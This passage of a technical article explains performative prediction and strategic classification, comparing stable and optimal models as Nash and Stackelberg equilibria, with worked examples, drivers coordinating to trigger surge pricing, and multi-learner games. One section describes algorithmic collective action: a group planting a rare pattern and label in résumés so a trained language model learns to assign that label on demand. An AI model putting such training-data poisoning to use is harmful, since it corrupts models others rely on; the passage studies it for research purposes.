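|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 (just above 0.50) | No |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 (just above 0.55) | No |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 (at 0.50) | No |

Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable, but only weakly, because the learner could refit to another threshold in the empty stretch without raising its error on the current data. Each of these thresholds gives a Nash equilibrium, and the learner's error differs between these equilibria.

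Retraining can settle on the worst of these equilibria. Suppose the learner can move the threshold only in steps of 0.01, and does so only when refitting offers an improvement. It starts at 0.5, which is right for the original scores, and finds a crowd of unqualified applicants at exactly 0.5. It moves to 0.51 to exclude them, the crowd forms again there, and this repeats until the threshold reaches 0.60. Half the crowd is qualified at that point, so retraining stops, with an error of 10 percent. A leader would choose 0.70 from the start. That choice is also a Nash equilibrium, unlike the leader's choice in the coin example, which isn't part of any Nash equilibrium.

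However, *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves that stable points cease to exist if a randomly chosen fraction of people, however small, don't game. Suppose that one applicant in ten in the threshold example never changes a score. At t = 0.7, the records now contain a few qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, so the learner refits to 0.5. Unqualified applicants then cluster at 0.5, and the learner raises the threshold again, so no threshold is stable. The optimal threshold is still 0.7, with an error of 2 percent, and it stays there as long as more than half of the applicants game. In this case the Stackelberg solution is more robust than the Nash one, although a learner that refits to its records would now move away from 0.7.

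Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute these problems to the assumption that people respond perfectly. If they did, there would always be a gap in scores just below the threshold, but a 2003 dataset of American credit scores shows no gap or jump, even though lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620. If each person instead responds to a slightly wrong version of the threshold, the data change smoothly with t and stable points exist again. The optimal threshold also becomes less demanding. In 2012, Brückner and co-authors noted that Stackelberg solutions tend to be very strict and proposed using Nash equilibria instead. In the original threshold example, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is a Nash equilibrium, so their proposal wouldn't determine which one to use.

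### How hard the leader's problem is

The threshold example is easy because the learner has only one number to choose. Hardt and colleagues show that many richer problems reduce to the same form. They call a cost *separable* if it can be written as

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

so that what a person pays to get from x to y is a price for y minus a credit for x. If the price of a profile is the cost of its books, for example, a household with 50 books that wants 100 pays for 50 more. Everyone who games then heads for the cheapest profile that the classifier accepts. Two classifiers with the same cheapest accepted price end up accepting the same people, however different they look, so the learner only has to choose that price. It can do this by trying a list of candidate prices, at most one more than the number of labeled examples, and keeping the one with the fewest errors.

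This works even when the true classifier h is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. But the method only comes close to the best accuracy possible given the gaming, and the gaming may have wiped out the fine distinctions that made h hard to learn. Still, the method doesn't seem to need a perfect cost function. Hardt and colleagues tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when the cost function was substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

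With other costs, different accepted profiles attract different people, so the learner has to consider combinations of profiles. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding the optimal classifier is then NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The problem remains NP-hard even if c is a metric (an ordinary distance, symmetric and never shortened by a detour) and the learner knows everyone's true label. Finding an approximate solution is also NP-hard if the allowed error shrinks like some power of 1/n, where n is the population size.

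A learner might settle for a local optimum, a classifier that it can't improve by changing the decision for just one profile. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one is PLS-hard. PLS is the class of local search problems, in which it is easy to check whether a small change improves a solution. Repeated improvements eventually reach a local optimum, because there are finitely many solutions, but this can take exponentially many steps. No known efficient method solves every problem in the class.

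The proof starts from the problem of splitting the nodes of a weighted network into two groups so that the total weight of the links between the groups is as large as possible, or at least can't be increased by moving one node. For each link of weight w, the construction includes some qualified applicants. The learner can't accept their profile, because a larger number of unqualified applicants would switch to it. But the qualified applicants will switch to the profile of the node at either end of their link if the learner accepts it. The applicants who start with a node's profile are unqualified, so accepting that profile also causes some errors.

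The numbers of applicants can be chosen so that the learner's accuracy tracks the weight of the split. Suppose a link of weight w has 2w qualified applicants, and each node has as many unqualified applicants as the total weight of its links. If the learner accepts exactly one end of a link, that link contributes 2w − w = w. If it accepts both ends, the link contributes 2w − 2w = 0, and if it accepts neither, the link also contributes 0. The learner therefore gains w exactly for the links between accepted and rejected nodes. So if no single change to the classifier improves its accuracy, no single move improves the corresponding split.

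At a local optimum in this sense, the learner still reasons as a leader, because it compares nearby classifiers *after* people have responded to each. A local optimum therefore isn't a stable model. Both hardness results concern the worst case and allow the learner to accept any set of profiles. They explain why no general method for leading is likely to be efficient, but they don't apply to a lender that only has to choose a cutoff.

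### Ties

So far each θ has had one best response. If the population has several, the leader needs to know which one to expect. It can hope for the kindest, as the usual convention does, or guard against the worst:

hopeful leader: minimize over θ the *lowest* Risk(θ, P(a)) among best responses a;

cautious leader: minimize over θ the *highest* Risk(θ, P(a)) among best responses a.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) defines the leader's problem by whichever of the follower's best responses is worst for the leader, and mentions averaging over the best responses as an alternative. In one example, an insurer (the leader) predicts claims from a car's safety features and color, and customers (the followers) can change either to lower their premium. Safety features reduce actual claims, while a new color changes only the prediction. If both changes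 lower the premium equally, a customer who cares only about the premium has no reason to prefer one, but the insurer's predictions will be much worse if customers choose the color. The paper also bounds the insurer's loss by the worst case over every change a customer could make. This bound is looser, but it doesn't require the insurer to know what customers want.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose the population in the coin example has no preference about the coin's lean, which can be anything from 0 to 0.4, and θ ranges from 0 to 0.5.

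| What the leader expects | Its choice of θ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The kindest response | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| An even average over responses | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| The response a = 0.1 + 0.3θ | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| The worst response | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The third row is the optimal model from the original coin example. Performative prediction needs no rule for breaking ties, because the distribution map specifies one response to each model. The performative risk of the optimal model therefore always lies between the hopeful leader's loss and the cautious leader's.

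Ties also mean that the leader's guarantee covers only equilibria that come from stable models. With this indifferent population, θ = a = 0.4 is another Nash equilibrium. Its loss is 0.09, and only the hopeful leader achieves a loss that low.

When people do have preferences, a leader can often avoid a tie with little loss. Suppose that the original scores in the threshold example came only in tenths. With a threshold of 0.7, an applicant at 0.5 would be indifferent between moving to the threshold and staying put, because the benefit and the burden of moving would both be 1. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent person stays put, so the learner wrongly rejects this applicant. Milli and colleagues assume that the person moves. With a threshold of 0.69, the assumption no longer matters, because the applicant gains 0.05 by moving, while applicants at 0.4 would still lose by moving.

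### Why one survey calls the optimum a Nash equilibrium

Kehrenberg and colleagues match the Nash equilibrium to *optimality*. They derive the leader's choice by substitution, as above, and then describe the result as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player has a reason to deviate if no one else changes their action.

The survey's statement is correct if "action" means a response rule, but not if it means a lean. If the population holds its lean fixed, as in the simultaneous game, the optimal model is not part of an equilibrium, because the learner would refit to 0.175. In the sequential game, the follower's strategy is a response rule, such as a = 0.1 + 0.3θ. If the population keeps to that rule, a learner that moves from 0.25 to another θ also changes the lean, and its loss becomes PR(θ), which is higher. The population can't gain by changing its rule either, so the optimal model and the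 response rule form a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. In the threshold example, the statement is true in both games, because 0.7 is stable as well as optimal.

Even in the sequential game, the Nash condition isn't enough to identify the optimal model. Suppose the population keeps the lean at 0.143 whatever the learner does. The learner's best reply is θ = 0.143, and a lean of 0.143 is the population's best response to that model. Neither side can gain by deviating, so the stable model is also part of a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. The population's rule would be a poor response to any other θ, but the Nash condition only requires it to be a best response to the θ the learner deploys.

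Game theorists exclude such rules by requiring the follower to best respond to every possible move by the leader. They call an equilibrium that meets this requirement subgame perfect. Hardt and colleagues accordingly describe their Stackelberg equilibrium as equivalent to a perfect equilibrium.

| Equilibrium | Follower's strategy | θ in the coin example |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, simultaneous game | One lean | 0.143 |
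| Nash, sequential game | Any response rule | 0.143, 0.25 and others |
| Subgame perfect, sequential game | A rule that is a best response to every θ | 0.25 |

The requirement rules out the constant lean of 0.143 because a population that saw θ = 0.25 would rather respond with 0.175. If the population could commit to the constant lean in advance, the learner could do no better than θ = 0.143.

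## The view that the population can move first

A bank that changes its scoring rule once a year gives applicants plenty of time to adapt to each version. But if an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the spammers will spend most of that week facing a filter that has already adjusted to the new messages. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order of play depends on relative speed, and that whichever side adapts more slowly leads.

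A player that updates many times between the other's updates has time to settle on its best response to the slower player's latest move. The slower player faces that response until it moves again, so it should choose with the response in mind, as a leader does.

A learner that updates more slowly than the population is the familiar Stackelberg leader, and its best choice is the optimal model. A learner that updates faster is a follower, which keeps refitting until it has the best model for the current data. Write Fit(a) for the model with the lowest loss on the data P(a). A population that leads then solves

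minimize C(Fit(a), a) over a,

where C is the population's loss, as before.

Zrnic and colleagues assume that the population adapts on a fixed schedule while the learner picks its own, so the learner decides who leads. They have in mind large platforms, which can react almost immediately and can estimate how fast their users adapt because they already monitor their data for shifts.

### What the population has to learn

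Neither player knows the other's loss, so the population has to find a good choice by trial and error. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the population has no regret in the long run, but the meaning of "no regret" depends on which player updates faster.

When the learner is slow, the population makes many choices while one model θ is in place. No regret means that the population's average loss over those choices approaches the minimum of C(θ, a) over a for that θ. Gradient descent achieves this if C is convex in a.

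With a fast learner, the population's average loss has to approach the lowest value of C(Fit(a), a). This is a much stronger requirement, because the comparison includes how the model would have reacted to each alternative. Suppose spammers always write whatever best evades the current filter, and the filter catches up every time. They might have done better with milder messages that led to a milder filter. Ordinary regret doesn't account for this, because it compares messages against the filters that were actually in place.

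So being slow is not enough to make the population a leader. If it best responds to the model it sees, while the learner refits to the data it sees, the two can only settle at a stable model. To lead, the population has to try different choices and remember how the learner reacted. Zrnic and colleagues note that methods for doing this exist when C(Fit(a), a) doesn't change too abruptly with a and the population's choices are bounded.

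It is less clear that real populations behave this way. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives two reasons regret is an awkward measure for people who face a classifier. The changes a person can make depend on their features, so the options vary from round to round, and the total number of options can be very large or infinite.

### The two convergence theorems

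The first theorem concerns a slow learner. Refitting would only take it to a stable model, so it experiments instead. In each round it shifts its model slightly in a random direction, waits for the population to adapt, and measures its loss. It then steps in the opposite direction, taking a larger step when the loss is larger. It therefore steps further away from bad directions than from good ones, and on average it moves toward lower loss. In the coin example, a learner at θ = 0.15 has a loss of 0.234 when it tries 0.1 and 0.226 when it tries 0.2, so on average it moves up toward the optimal model at 0.25.

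Zrnic and colleagues prove that this works if the performative risk is convex, the losses satisfy some boundedness and smoothness conditions, and the population makes enough updates per round. Over T rounds, the learner's total excess loss compared with the optimal model grows no faster than √d · T^(3/4), where d is the number of parameters. The bound on the average excess loss per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

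In this theorem, "enough updates" means that the number of updates per round goes to infinity. A second result shows that a fixed number per round is enough if the population uses gradient descent on a suitably curved loss and starts each round where it left off. The learner's steps shrink over time, so the population has less to adjust to after each one.

The other main theorem concerns a fast learner, which refits until its model is close to Fit(a) before the population moves again. The population's loss from choosing a is then close to C(Fit(a), a). Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the population has no regret in the stronger sense and adjusts its choices continuously, both players' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the population leads.

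Once the learner refits fast enough, assuming that the population has no regret is almost the same as assuming that it finds the leader's choice, so much of this conclusion is already in the assumption. The theorem is more informative about the learner, which becomes a follower just by retraining quickly, without foresight or knowledge of C. The speed gap also matters more here, because the theorem lets the number of refits between population updates go to infinity, and there is no companion result for a fixed number.

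### A regression where both sides gain

Zrnic and colleagues use a linear regression to show that a learner might want to let the population move first.

Take a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and a true coefficient of 1. The learner's loss is half the squared error, so without manipulation the best model is θ = 1. People want high predictions, and each of them can shift the feature by up to B = 2 without changing the outcome. If everyone shifts it by a, the average prediction rises by aθ, which is the population's gain. Apart from noise that no model could remove, the learner's expected loss is

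½(1 − θ)² + ½a²θ².

The first term is the cost of using the wrong coefficient, and the second is the cost of relying on a manipulated feature.

If the learner leads, it knows that people will shift the feature by 2 for any positive θ. It therefore minimizes ½(1 − θ)² + 2θ², which gives θ = 0.2. The learner loses 0.4 and the population gains 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

If the population leads, it knows the learner will respond to a shift of a with θ = 1/(1 + a²), so the population's gain is a/(1 + a²).

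| Shift a | Learner's response θ | Population's gain | Learner's loss beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The population does best with a shift of 1, half the largest shift it could make. A larger shift would make the learner rely so little on the feature that the population would lose more than it gained. When the population leads instead of the learner, the population's gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the learner's loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

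The learner's own solution, θ = 0.2, is also stable. When people shift the feature by 2, the model that best fits the resulting data is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. The same holds with several features. If β is the vector of true coefficients, a learner that leads chooses β/(1 + B²), people respond with a shift of length B in the direction of β, and the best fit to those data is again β/(1 + B²). The Nash equilibrium and the learner-led Stackelberg equilibrium are therefore the same, and the learner gains nothing by anticipating people's response. With one feature, this is because people shift by the full 2 whatever positive θ the learner chooses, so a small change in θ doesn't affect the shift and the steering term is zero.

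The leader's guarantee still holds, but it compares leading only with moving at the same time, not with following. When B is 1 or less, the learner has the same loss whether it leads or follows, because the population uses its whole budget either way.

However, the example depends on the model having no constant term. With one, the learner could subtract the common shift from every prediction and do as well as if nobody had manipulated anything, regardless of which side led. So the regression proves that both sides can prefer the population to lead, but it is weak evidence that they often do.

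### Classification and simulations

Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label. In their version, only people with the unfavorable label can shift their features, by at most B. For any model, the shift that helps these people most also hurts the learner most, so a leading population that shifts less can only help the learner. The proof also shows that the learner-led solution fits its own data best, so anticipating the population's response again gives the learner no advantage over a stable model. The theorem guarantees only that neither side does worse when the population leads, so the two orders of play may give the same result.

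To see when they differ, Zrnic and colleagues ran simulations with 100 artificial data points. The first set used one feature, centered at 2 for people with the favorable label and at −2 for the rest. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds. In every round, the faster player made 200 updates by gradient descent, while the slower player used the random-step method.

| Limit on manipulation | Share with the favorable label | Result |
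|---|---|---|
| B = 2 | 10% or 50% | Both sides do better when the population leads |
| B = 2 | 90% | The two equilibria coincide |
| B = 1 | All shares tested | The two equilibria coincide |

The gap vanishes when people can't manipulate much, or when few people have a reason to.

A second set of experiments used two features and 100 updates per round, and replaced the fixed budget with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the shift. Under this penalty, people shift less when the model gives the features less weight, so a learner that leads can discourage manipulation. Still, at λ = 1 both sides did better when the population led. At λ = 20, where shifting is penalized more heavily, the gap was smaller, and it vanished when 90 percent of people had the favorable label. The advantage of following therefore isn't just a side effect of the fixed budget. However, at one slow update a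 day, the 50,000 rounds would take about 137 years.

### Who would rather lead

In other games, the preferences about who moves first can differ. When one player's loss is the other's gain, following is never worse than leading, because the follower sees the leader's choice before making its own. In strategic classification, the players usually have some common interest as well, so which role is better depends on the details of the game.

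In the coin example, the population's loss is C(θ, a) = ½(a − b)² − εθa and the learner responds with θ = a. A population that moves first would therefore choose a = b/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

| Who leads | θ | a | Learner's loss | Population's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Nash) | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.2296 | −0.0052 |
| Learner | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.2250 | −0.0103 |
| Population | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.1875 | −0.0075 |

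Both sides do better with a leader than without one, but each would rather the other led. If the faster side follows, each would then try to be the faster one. Zrnic and colleagues mention the opposite problem, in which both sides prefer to lead and can choose their own pace. Each would then try to be slower than the other, and they might never interact.

The last row of the table depends on more than the distribution map. Suppose we add to C a term that depends only on θ, such as a general dislike of extreme predictions. The population's best response to every model stays the same, and so does D(θ). But a leading population would now choose a different a, because it can influence θ. Performative prediction normally specifies only D(θ), which is not enough to determine what a leading population would do.

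### Drivers who log off together

A population can follow without coordinating, but leading without coordination is harder. In the regression, a leading population shifts the feature by 1 and gets θ = 0.5. Any one person could instead shift by 2 and raise their own prediction by 1 rather than 0.5, with almost no effect on the model. If everyone does this, the learner cuts θ to 0.2 and each person's prediction rises by only 0.4. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by representing the whole population with a single choice a. A fast learner that faces many independent individuals seems more likely to end up at the stable model.

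Some populations do coordinate. Ride-hailing platforms raise fares when drivers are scarce (surge pricing), and drivers have exploited this by logging off together. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) used interviews and forum data to study how Uber drivers resist and game the company's algorithms. A 2017 University of Warwick press release described related research by Möhlmann, Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson, who interviewed drivers in New York and London and analyzed 1,012 posts from a drivers' forum, where one driver urged others to "stay logged off until surge." Zrnic and colleagues cite these drivers as a population that moves first, with the pricing algorithm as the follower.

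*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to work out when drivers have a reason to join in. Two drivers compete for an average of D rides, where D is between 1 and 2. Each can stay online or log off briefly, which raises the fare, and then return to collect it. But if only one logs off, the other is first in line for a customer. With S drivers online, and S no larger than D, the fare is

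base fare + maximum surge × (D − S)/D.

If both drivers stay online, they get only the base fare. The table shows one driver's expected earnings for a base fare of $10.

| D and maximum surge | Both online | Only this driver offline | Only this driver online | Both offline | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and $4 | $6.00 | $2.13 | $10.67 | $8.40 | Both online |
| 1.2 and $10 | $6.00 | $2.33 | $11.67 | $12.00 | Both online, or both offline |
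| 1.8 and $10 | $9.00 | $11.56 | $14.44 | $18.00 | Both offline |

In the first row, the drivers would both earn more if both logged off, but each does better by staying online, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the regression. In the second row, a driver gains by logging off only if the other does too. In the third, demand is so high that a driver gains by logging off even if the other stays online. Schröder and colleagues find that drivers have less opportunity to gain by logging off if higher fares deter customers.

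Schröder and colleagues also found that fares at Reagan National Airport near Washington surged repeatedly in the evening, with no apparent link to the number of seats on arriving planes. News reports had described drivers there switching off their apps. They studied 137 locations in 59 urban areas and found similar patterns in cities including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. They acknowledge that these patterns don't prove drivers caused every surge.

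The drivers anticipated how the algorithm would react, but they don't fit the theorem exactly, because they come back online and take a customer before the fare can fall. They need an algorithm that reacts quickly to their absence but not to their return.

### Algorithmic collective action

A group that controls some of the training data can send a more precise signal than logging off. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study a group whose members agree how to change their data before a firm trains a model on it. They call this a "conceptual reversal" of strategic classification, because the people now anticipate the firm.

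Suppose freelancers want a platform's model to classify them as skilled web developers. They agree to put a rare but harmless pattern in their résumés, such as an unusual dash, and to label those résumés "web developer". If the model learns to associate the pattern with the label, anyone who adds the pattern later will get the label.

Let q be the group's share of the population, and let ξ be the share of unmodified résumés that already look like résumés with the pattern. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the result for a firm that chooses the best possible classifier:

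success rate ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − q)/q.

The proof uses the fact that the classifier can assign a patterned résumé a different label from the group's only if outsiders supply at least as many copies of that résumé as the group does. Outsiders' patterned résumés make up at most a fraction ξ(1 − q) of all the data, so the group loses on at most that fraction, out of its total share of q. If the pattern occurs naturally in one résumé in a thousand, a group of 1 percent succeeds at least 90 percent of the time.

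Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They ran more than 2,000 training runs of a language model that assigned up to ten skills to each résumé. When the group could change both text and labels, it could control the model's output by changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to modify about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target label, or between 1 and 5 percent of all résumés. It could then get the label onto the model's list of skills, but not reliably into first place.

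The group had more influence when the model trained for longer. This makes sense if the learner is a follower, since a model that fits its data more closely also responds more precisely to the data the group has planted.

A group can also steer a numerical prediction. Suppose a learner predicts the average of the data it receives, and the outsiders' average is 10. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population can move the prediction to 11 if its members report 30. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues extend this to any convex loss. A model is the best fit when the slope of the loss, averaged over all data points, is zero, so the group supplies data whose slopes cancel everyone else's at the model it wants. A target that fits the outsiders' data less well requires a larger group or more extreme reports.

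These results don't require a speed gap, because the group acts before the firm trains. They also don't quite describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, because they guarantee a level of success without showing that the group has chosen its best strategy.

The group still has to form, and people outside it may share the benefits without joining. Suppose that full success is worth 1, each member gives up 0.1 to join, and outsiders get 80 percent of the benefit. At a success rate S, joining is worthwhile only if S − 0.1 > 0.8S, so S must exceed 0.5. Below that point nobody has a reason to join, even though everyone would be better off if enough people did. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that someone may have to subsidize the first members.

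Groups may also know too little to plan well, or interfere with each other. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives guarantees that a group can compute from its members' data alone. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) considers several groups that act on the same classifier at once. The success it can guarantee each group depends on the sizes of all the groups and how closely their goals align.

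## Where the two-player picture does not fit

Drivers who log off together to raise fares are pursuing a goal, so it makes sense to call them a player. But a borrower who defaults because the model's high interest rate made the loan unaffordable is not trying to achieve anything by defaulting. Performative prediction represents both cases with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from each model but does not specify a player or a goal.

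### Inventing a goal for any response

Any response can be written as a best response. Suppose that model θ brings about the choice R(θ), for whatever reason. Give the population a loss of 0 if it chooses R(θ) and a loss of 1 if it chooses anything else. R(θ) is then the only best response to θ. In the coin example, a smoother loss does the same job:

C(θ, a) = (a − b − εθ)².

This is zero when a = b + εθ and positive otherwise, so the coin's actual behavior is its best response. With this loss, the proofs that stable models are Nash equilibria and optimal models are Stackelberg equilibria both work. But the same construction works for every R, so saying that the population best responds doesn't rule out any R.

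We therefore can't use the correspondence to tell whether a model is good or bad for the population. The table compares three losses that all lead to the same response, a = 0.1 + 0.3θ. The second is the loss used earlier for the coin, and the third adds a penalty for extreme predictions.

| Population's loss C(θ, a) | At the stable model | At the optimal model | Population prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
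| (a − b − εθ)² | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| ½(a − b)² − εθa | −0.0052 | −0.0103 | The optimal model |
| ½(a − b)² − εθa + 0.2θ² | −0.0011 | 0.0022 | The stable model |

The learner's data are the same in all three cases, so no amount of data on how the population responds to models would show which row is right.

Unlike a real goal, an invented one also doesn't help the learner predict responses it hasn't yet seen, such as those that follow a change in circumstances. If the penalty for moving the lean doubled, a population with the second loss would respond half as much, with a = 0.1 + 0.15θ. The stable model would fall to 0.118 and the optimal one to 0.143. Doubling the invented loss would not change the response, because the loss would have the same minimum.

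Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a related result for classification. Almost any distribution map that leaves the share of qualified people unchanged can be the combined response of some collection of individuals. They assign each person a response rule without modeling the motive behind it, because responses are observable and motives are harder to infer.

The claim that people best respond becomes testable once we restrict what their goals can be. Suppose that everyone gets a fixed benefit from acceptance and loses more the further they move their features. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the combined response then can't be continuous unless nobody responds. The smooth credit scores mentioned earlier suggest that this prediction sometimes fails.

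They also cite a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and co-authors, who rewarded participants if an app guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who could see the app's decision rule tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but their responses varied widely. Those who couldn't see it often changed theirs in the wrong direction.

Even a jump in the data may not be caused by the people the data describe. The distribution of scores on New York's high school exit exams used to jump at the pass marks. According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, teachers caused the jumps by raising scores that fell just short, and the jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures. A modeler who treated the students as the second player would have estimated their cost of studying from their teachers' behavior.

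### When only some people respond

A population can also mix people who respond strategically with people who don't. In the earlier threshold example, if one applicant in ten never games, no threshold is stable and retraining cycles. The learner again climbs from 0.5 in steps of 0.01 to exclude the crowd of unqualified applicants. At 0.59, moving up again would reject too many qualified applicants to be worthwhile. But the records now also contain some honest, qualified applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.59, and the learner can accept them without adding errors on those records by going back to 0.5. The crowd then re-forms at 0.5, and the climb starts over. The average error over the cycle is about 14 percent, compared with 2 percent at the optimal threshold of 0.7.

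Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that retraining oscillates in this way for any share of non-strategic people strictly between 0 and 1. The highest point of the cycle falls as that share rises. In the threshold example, it is close to 0.6 when almost everyone games and about 0.57 when half do.

This can still be described as a game if the non-strategic applicants are treated as people for whom gaming is never worth the effort. But the game has no Nash equilibrium unless the learner randomizes. The jump in the applicants' response causes this, not the mixture of strategic and non-strategic applicants. If people's imperfect responses smooth out the jump, adding non-strategic people doesn't bring it back, and Jagadeesan and colleagues show that at least a locally stable model still exists (roughly, one that small adjustments don't improve).

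### Responses with memory

The distribution map D(θ) depends only on the model currently deployed, but people may need months to learn what a lender rewards, and a credit history reflects years of earlier lending rules. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) replace D(θ) with a transition map, Tr(d; θ), which gives the next data distribution when the current one is d and the learner deploys θ. In the first version of the paper, they describe the population in Perdomo and colleagues' framework as a "myopic adversary" that sees only the latest model.

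If Tr isn't too sensitive, deploying the same model repeatedly makes the data settle on a distribution d_θ. Brown and colleagues call a model and its settled distribution a stable pair if the model has the lowest loss on that distribution. Their optimal model is the one with the lowest loss on its own settled distribution. Both definitions are the old ones with d_θ in place of D(θ), so the two-player picture still describes where the learner ends up if it waits long enough.

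It doesn't describe the path. In one of the paper's examples, a fraction δ of the data reflects the current model and the rest carries over. For the coin with δ = 0.2, this means

a_t = 0.8a_{t−1} + 0.2(0.1 + 0.3θ_t).

The stable and optimal models are still 0.143 and 0.25, but each round of retraining now closes only 14 percent of the remaining distance to the stable model, down from 70 percent.

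Switching from the stable model to the optimal one also has a cost up front. In the first round the lean has barely moved, and the loss rises from 0.2296 to 0.2379. The optimal model does worse than the stable one for five rounds, and it takes fourteen to make up the early losses. A leader's best choice therefore depends on how much it cares about later rounds, which a map without memory has no way to represent. If it cares only about the long run, it chooses 0.25. If in every round it minimizes only that round's loss, while allowing for the fifth of the response that arrives at once, it settles at

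θ = b/(1 − ε − δε) = 0.1/0.64, or about 0.156.

A learner that gives some weight to the future ends up in between.

Memory can also stop retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the model's prediction. A learner with squared loss predicts the previous outcome, so θ = d and the next outcome is 1 + 2εd. With ε = 0.6, each change in the model is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so retraining diverges. Without the εd term, each change would be only 0.6 times as large as the one before, and retraining would converge. With the term, raising θ by 1 and holding it there raises the next outcome by 0.6 and the long-run outcome by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5.

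People may also respond at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated lending to three groups, each made up of the same 18,357 credit records. One group responded to the current model, another to the previous one and the last to the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the slower groups were responding to models that the lender had already replaced, so the population as a whole was not best responding to any single model. The fastest group received 2.37 percent more favorable predictions than the slowest over those rounds. Retraining only every third round, so that all the groups could catch up, reduced the gap only to 2.09 percent.

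In some models with memory, nobody changes their behavior, and the data respond to the predictive model because the mix of people changes. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies a population of several groups. Each group's data stay fixed, but its share of the population changes depending on how accurate the predictive model is for that group.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that Brown and colleagues' setting can be modeled as a Markov decision process, a standard model of one decision-maker in a changing environment. The state is the current data distribution, the action is the model to deploy, and the reward depends on the performative risk. This description has no second player, and it leaves nothing out if the population has no goals.

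### What remains of the game reading

These objections concern the population, whereas the distinction between stable and optimal models concerns the learner. The learner leaves out the steering term if it takes the data as given, and includes it if it anticipates how its model will change the data. Neither calculation uses the population's loss C, so the difference would be the same whether the lean came from strategic borrowers, the burden of high interest rates or a machine attached to the coin.

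In that sense, "Nash" and "Stackelberg" are accurate names for two ways of choosing a model, even when there is no second player. But conclusions about the population's welfare, or about what it would do if it moved first, require evidence of what the population wants.

### Several learners

Banks compete with other banks, and an applicant's behavior may depend on all their lending rules. The game then has more than one player even if the population has no goals. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies games among n learners whose data depend on everyone's models. One of its examples is navigation apps that forecast travel times. Drivers choose routes based on the forecasts, so the apps together affect the traffic that each app predicts.

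Let learner i choose θ_i, and write θ_−i for the other learners' models. Narang and colleagues define two equilibria. When each learner's loss depends on other models only through the data, the definitions are as follows, where the conditions must hold for every learner i and every alternative θ_i′:

performatively stable equilibrium: Risk_i(θ_i, D_i(θ_i, θ_−i)) ≤ Risk_i(θ_i′, D_i(θ_i, θ_−i));

Nash equilibrium: Risk_i(θ_i, D_i(θ_i, θ_−i)) ≤ Risk_i(θ_i′, D_i(θ_i′, θ_−i)).

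Both conditions hold the other learners' models fixed. They differ only in the last term, where the data respond to learner i's own change of model under the Nash condition but not under the stable condition. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions). It defines stability by scoring an alternative policy in the environment that the current policies created, so the alternative "does not receive its own performative effect."

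With one learner, there are no other models to hold fixed, so this Nash condition is the definition of an optimal model. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) treats optimality as the one-player case of Nash equilibrium, and *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) presents its Nash equilibrium as a generalization of the optimal policy.

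This is consistent with the match between Nash equilibria and *stable* models, because the games have different players. Narang and colleagues count only the learners as players. They note that there may also be a Stackelberg game between the learners and strategic users, and they include the users' reaction in D_i. If the population is also a player, the stable equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which all n learners and the population choose at once. In that larger game, their Nash equilibrium is the outcome when the learners choose simultaneously and the population then responds. The rest of this section calls it the *anticipating equilibrium*.

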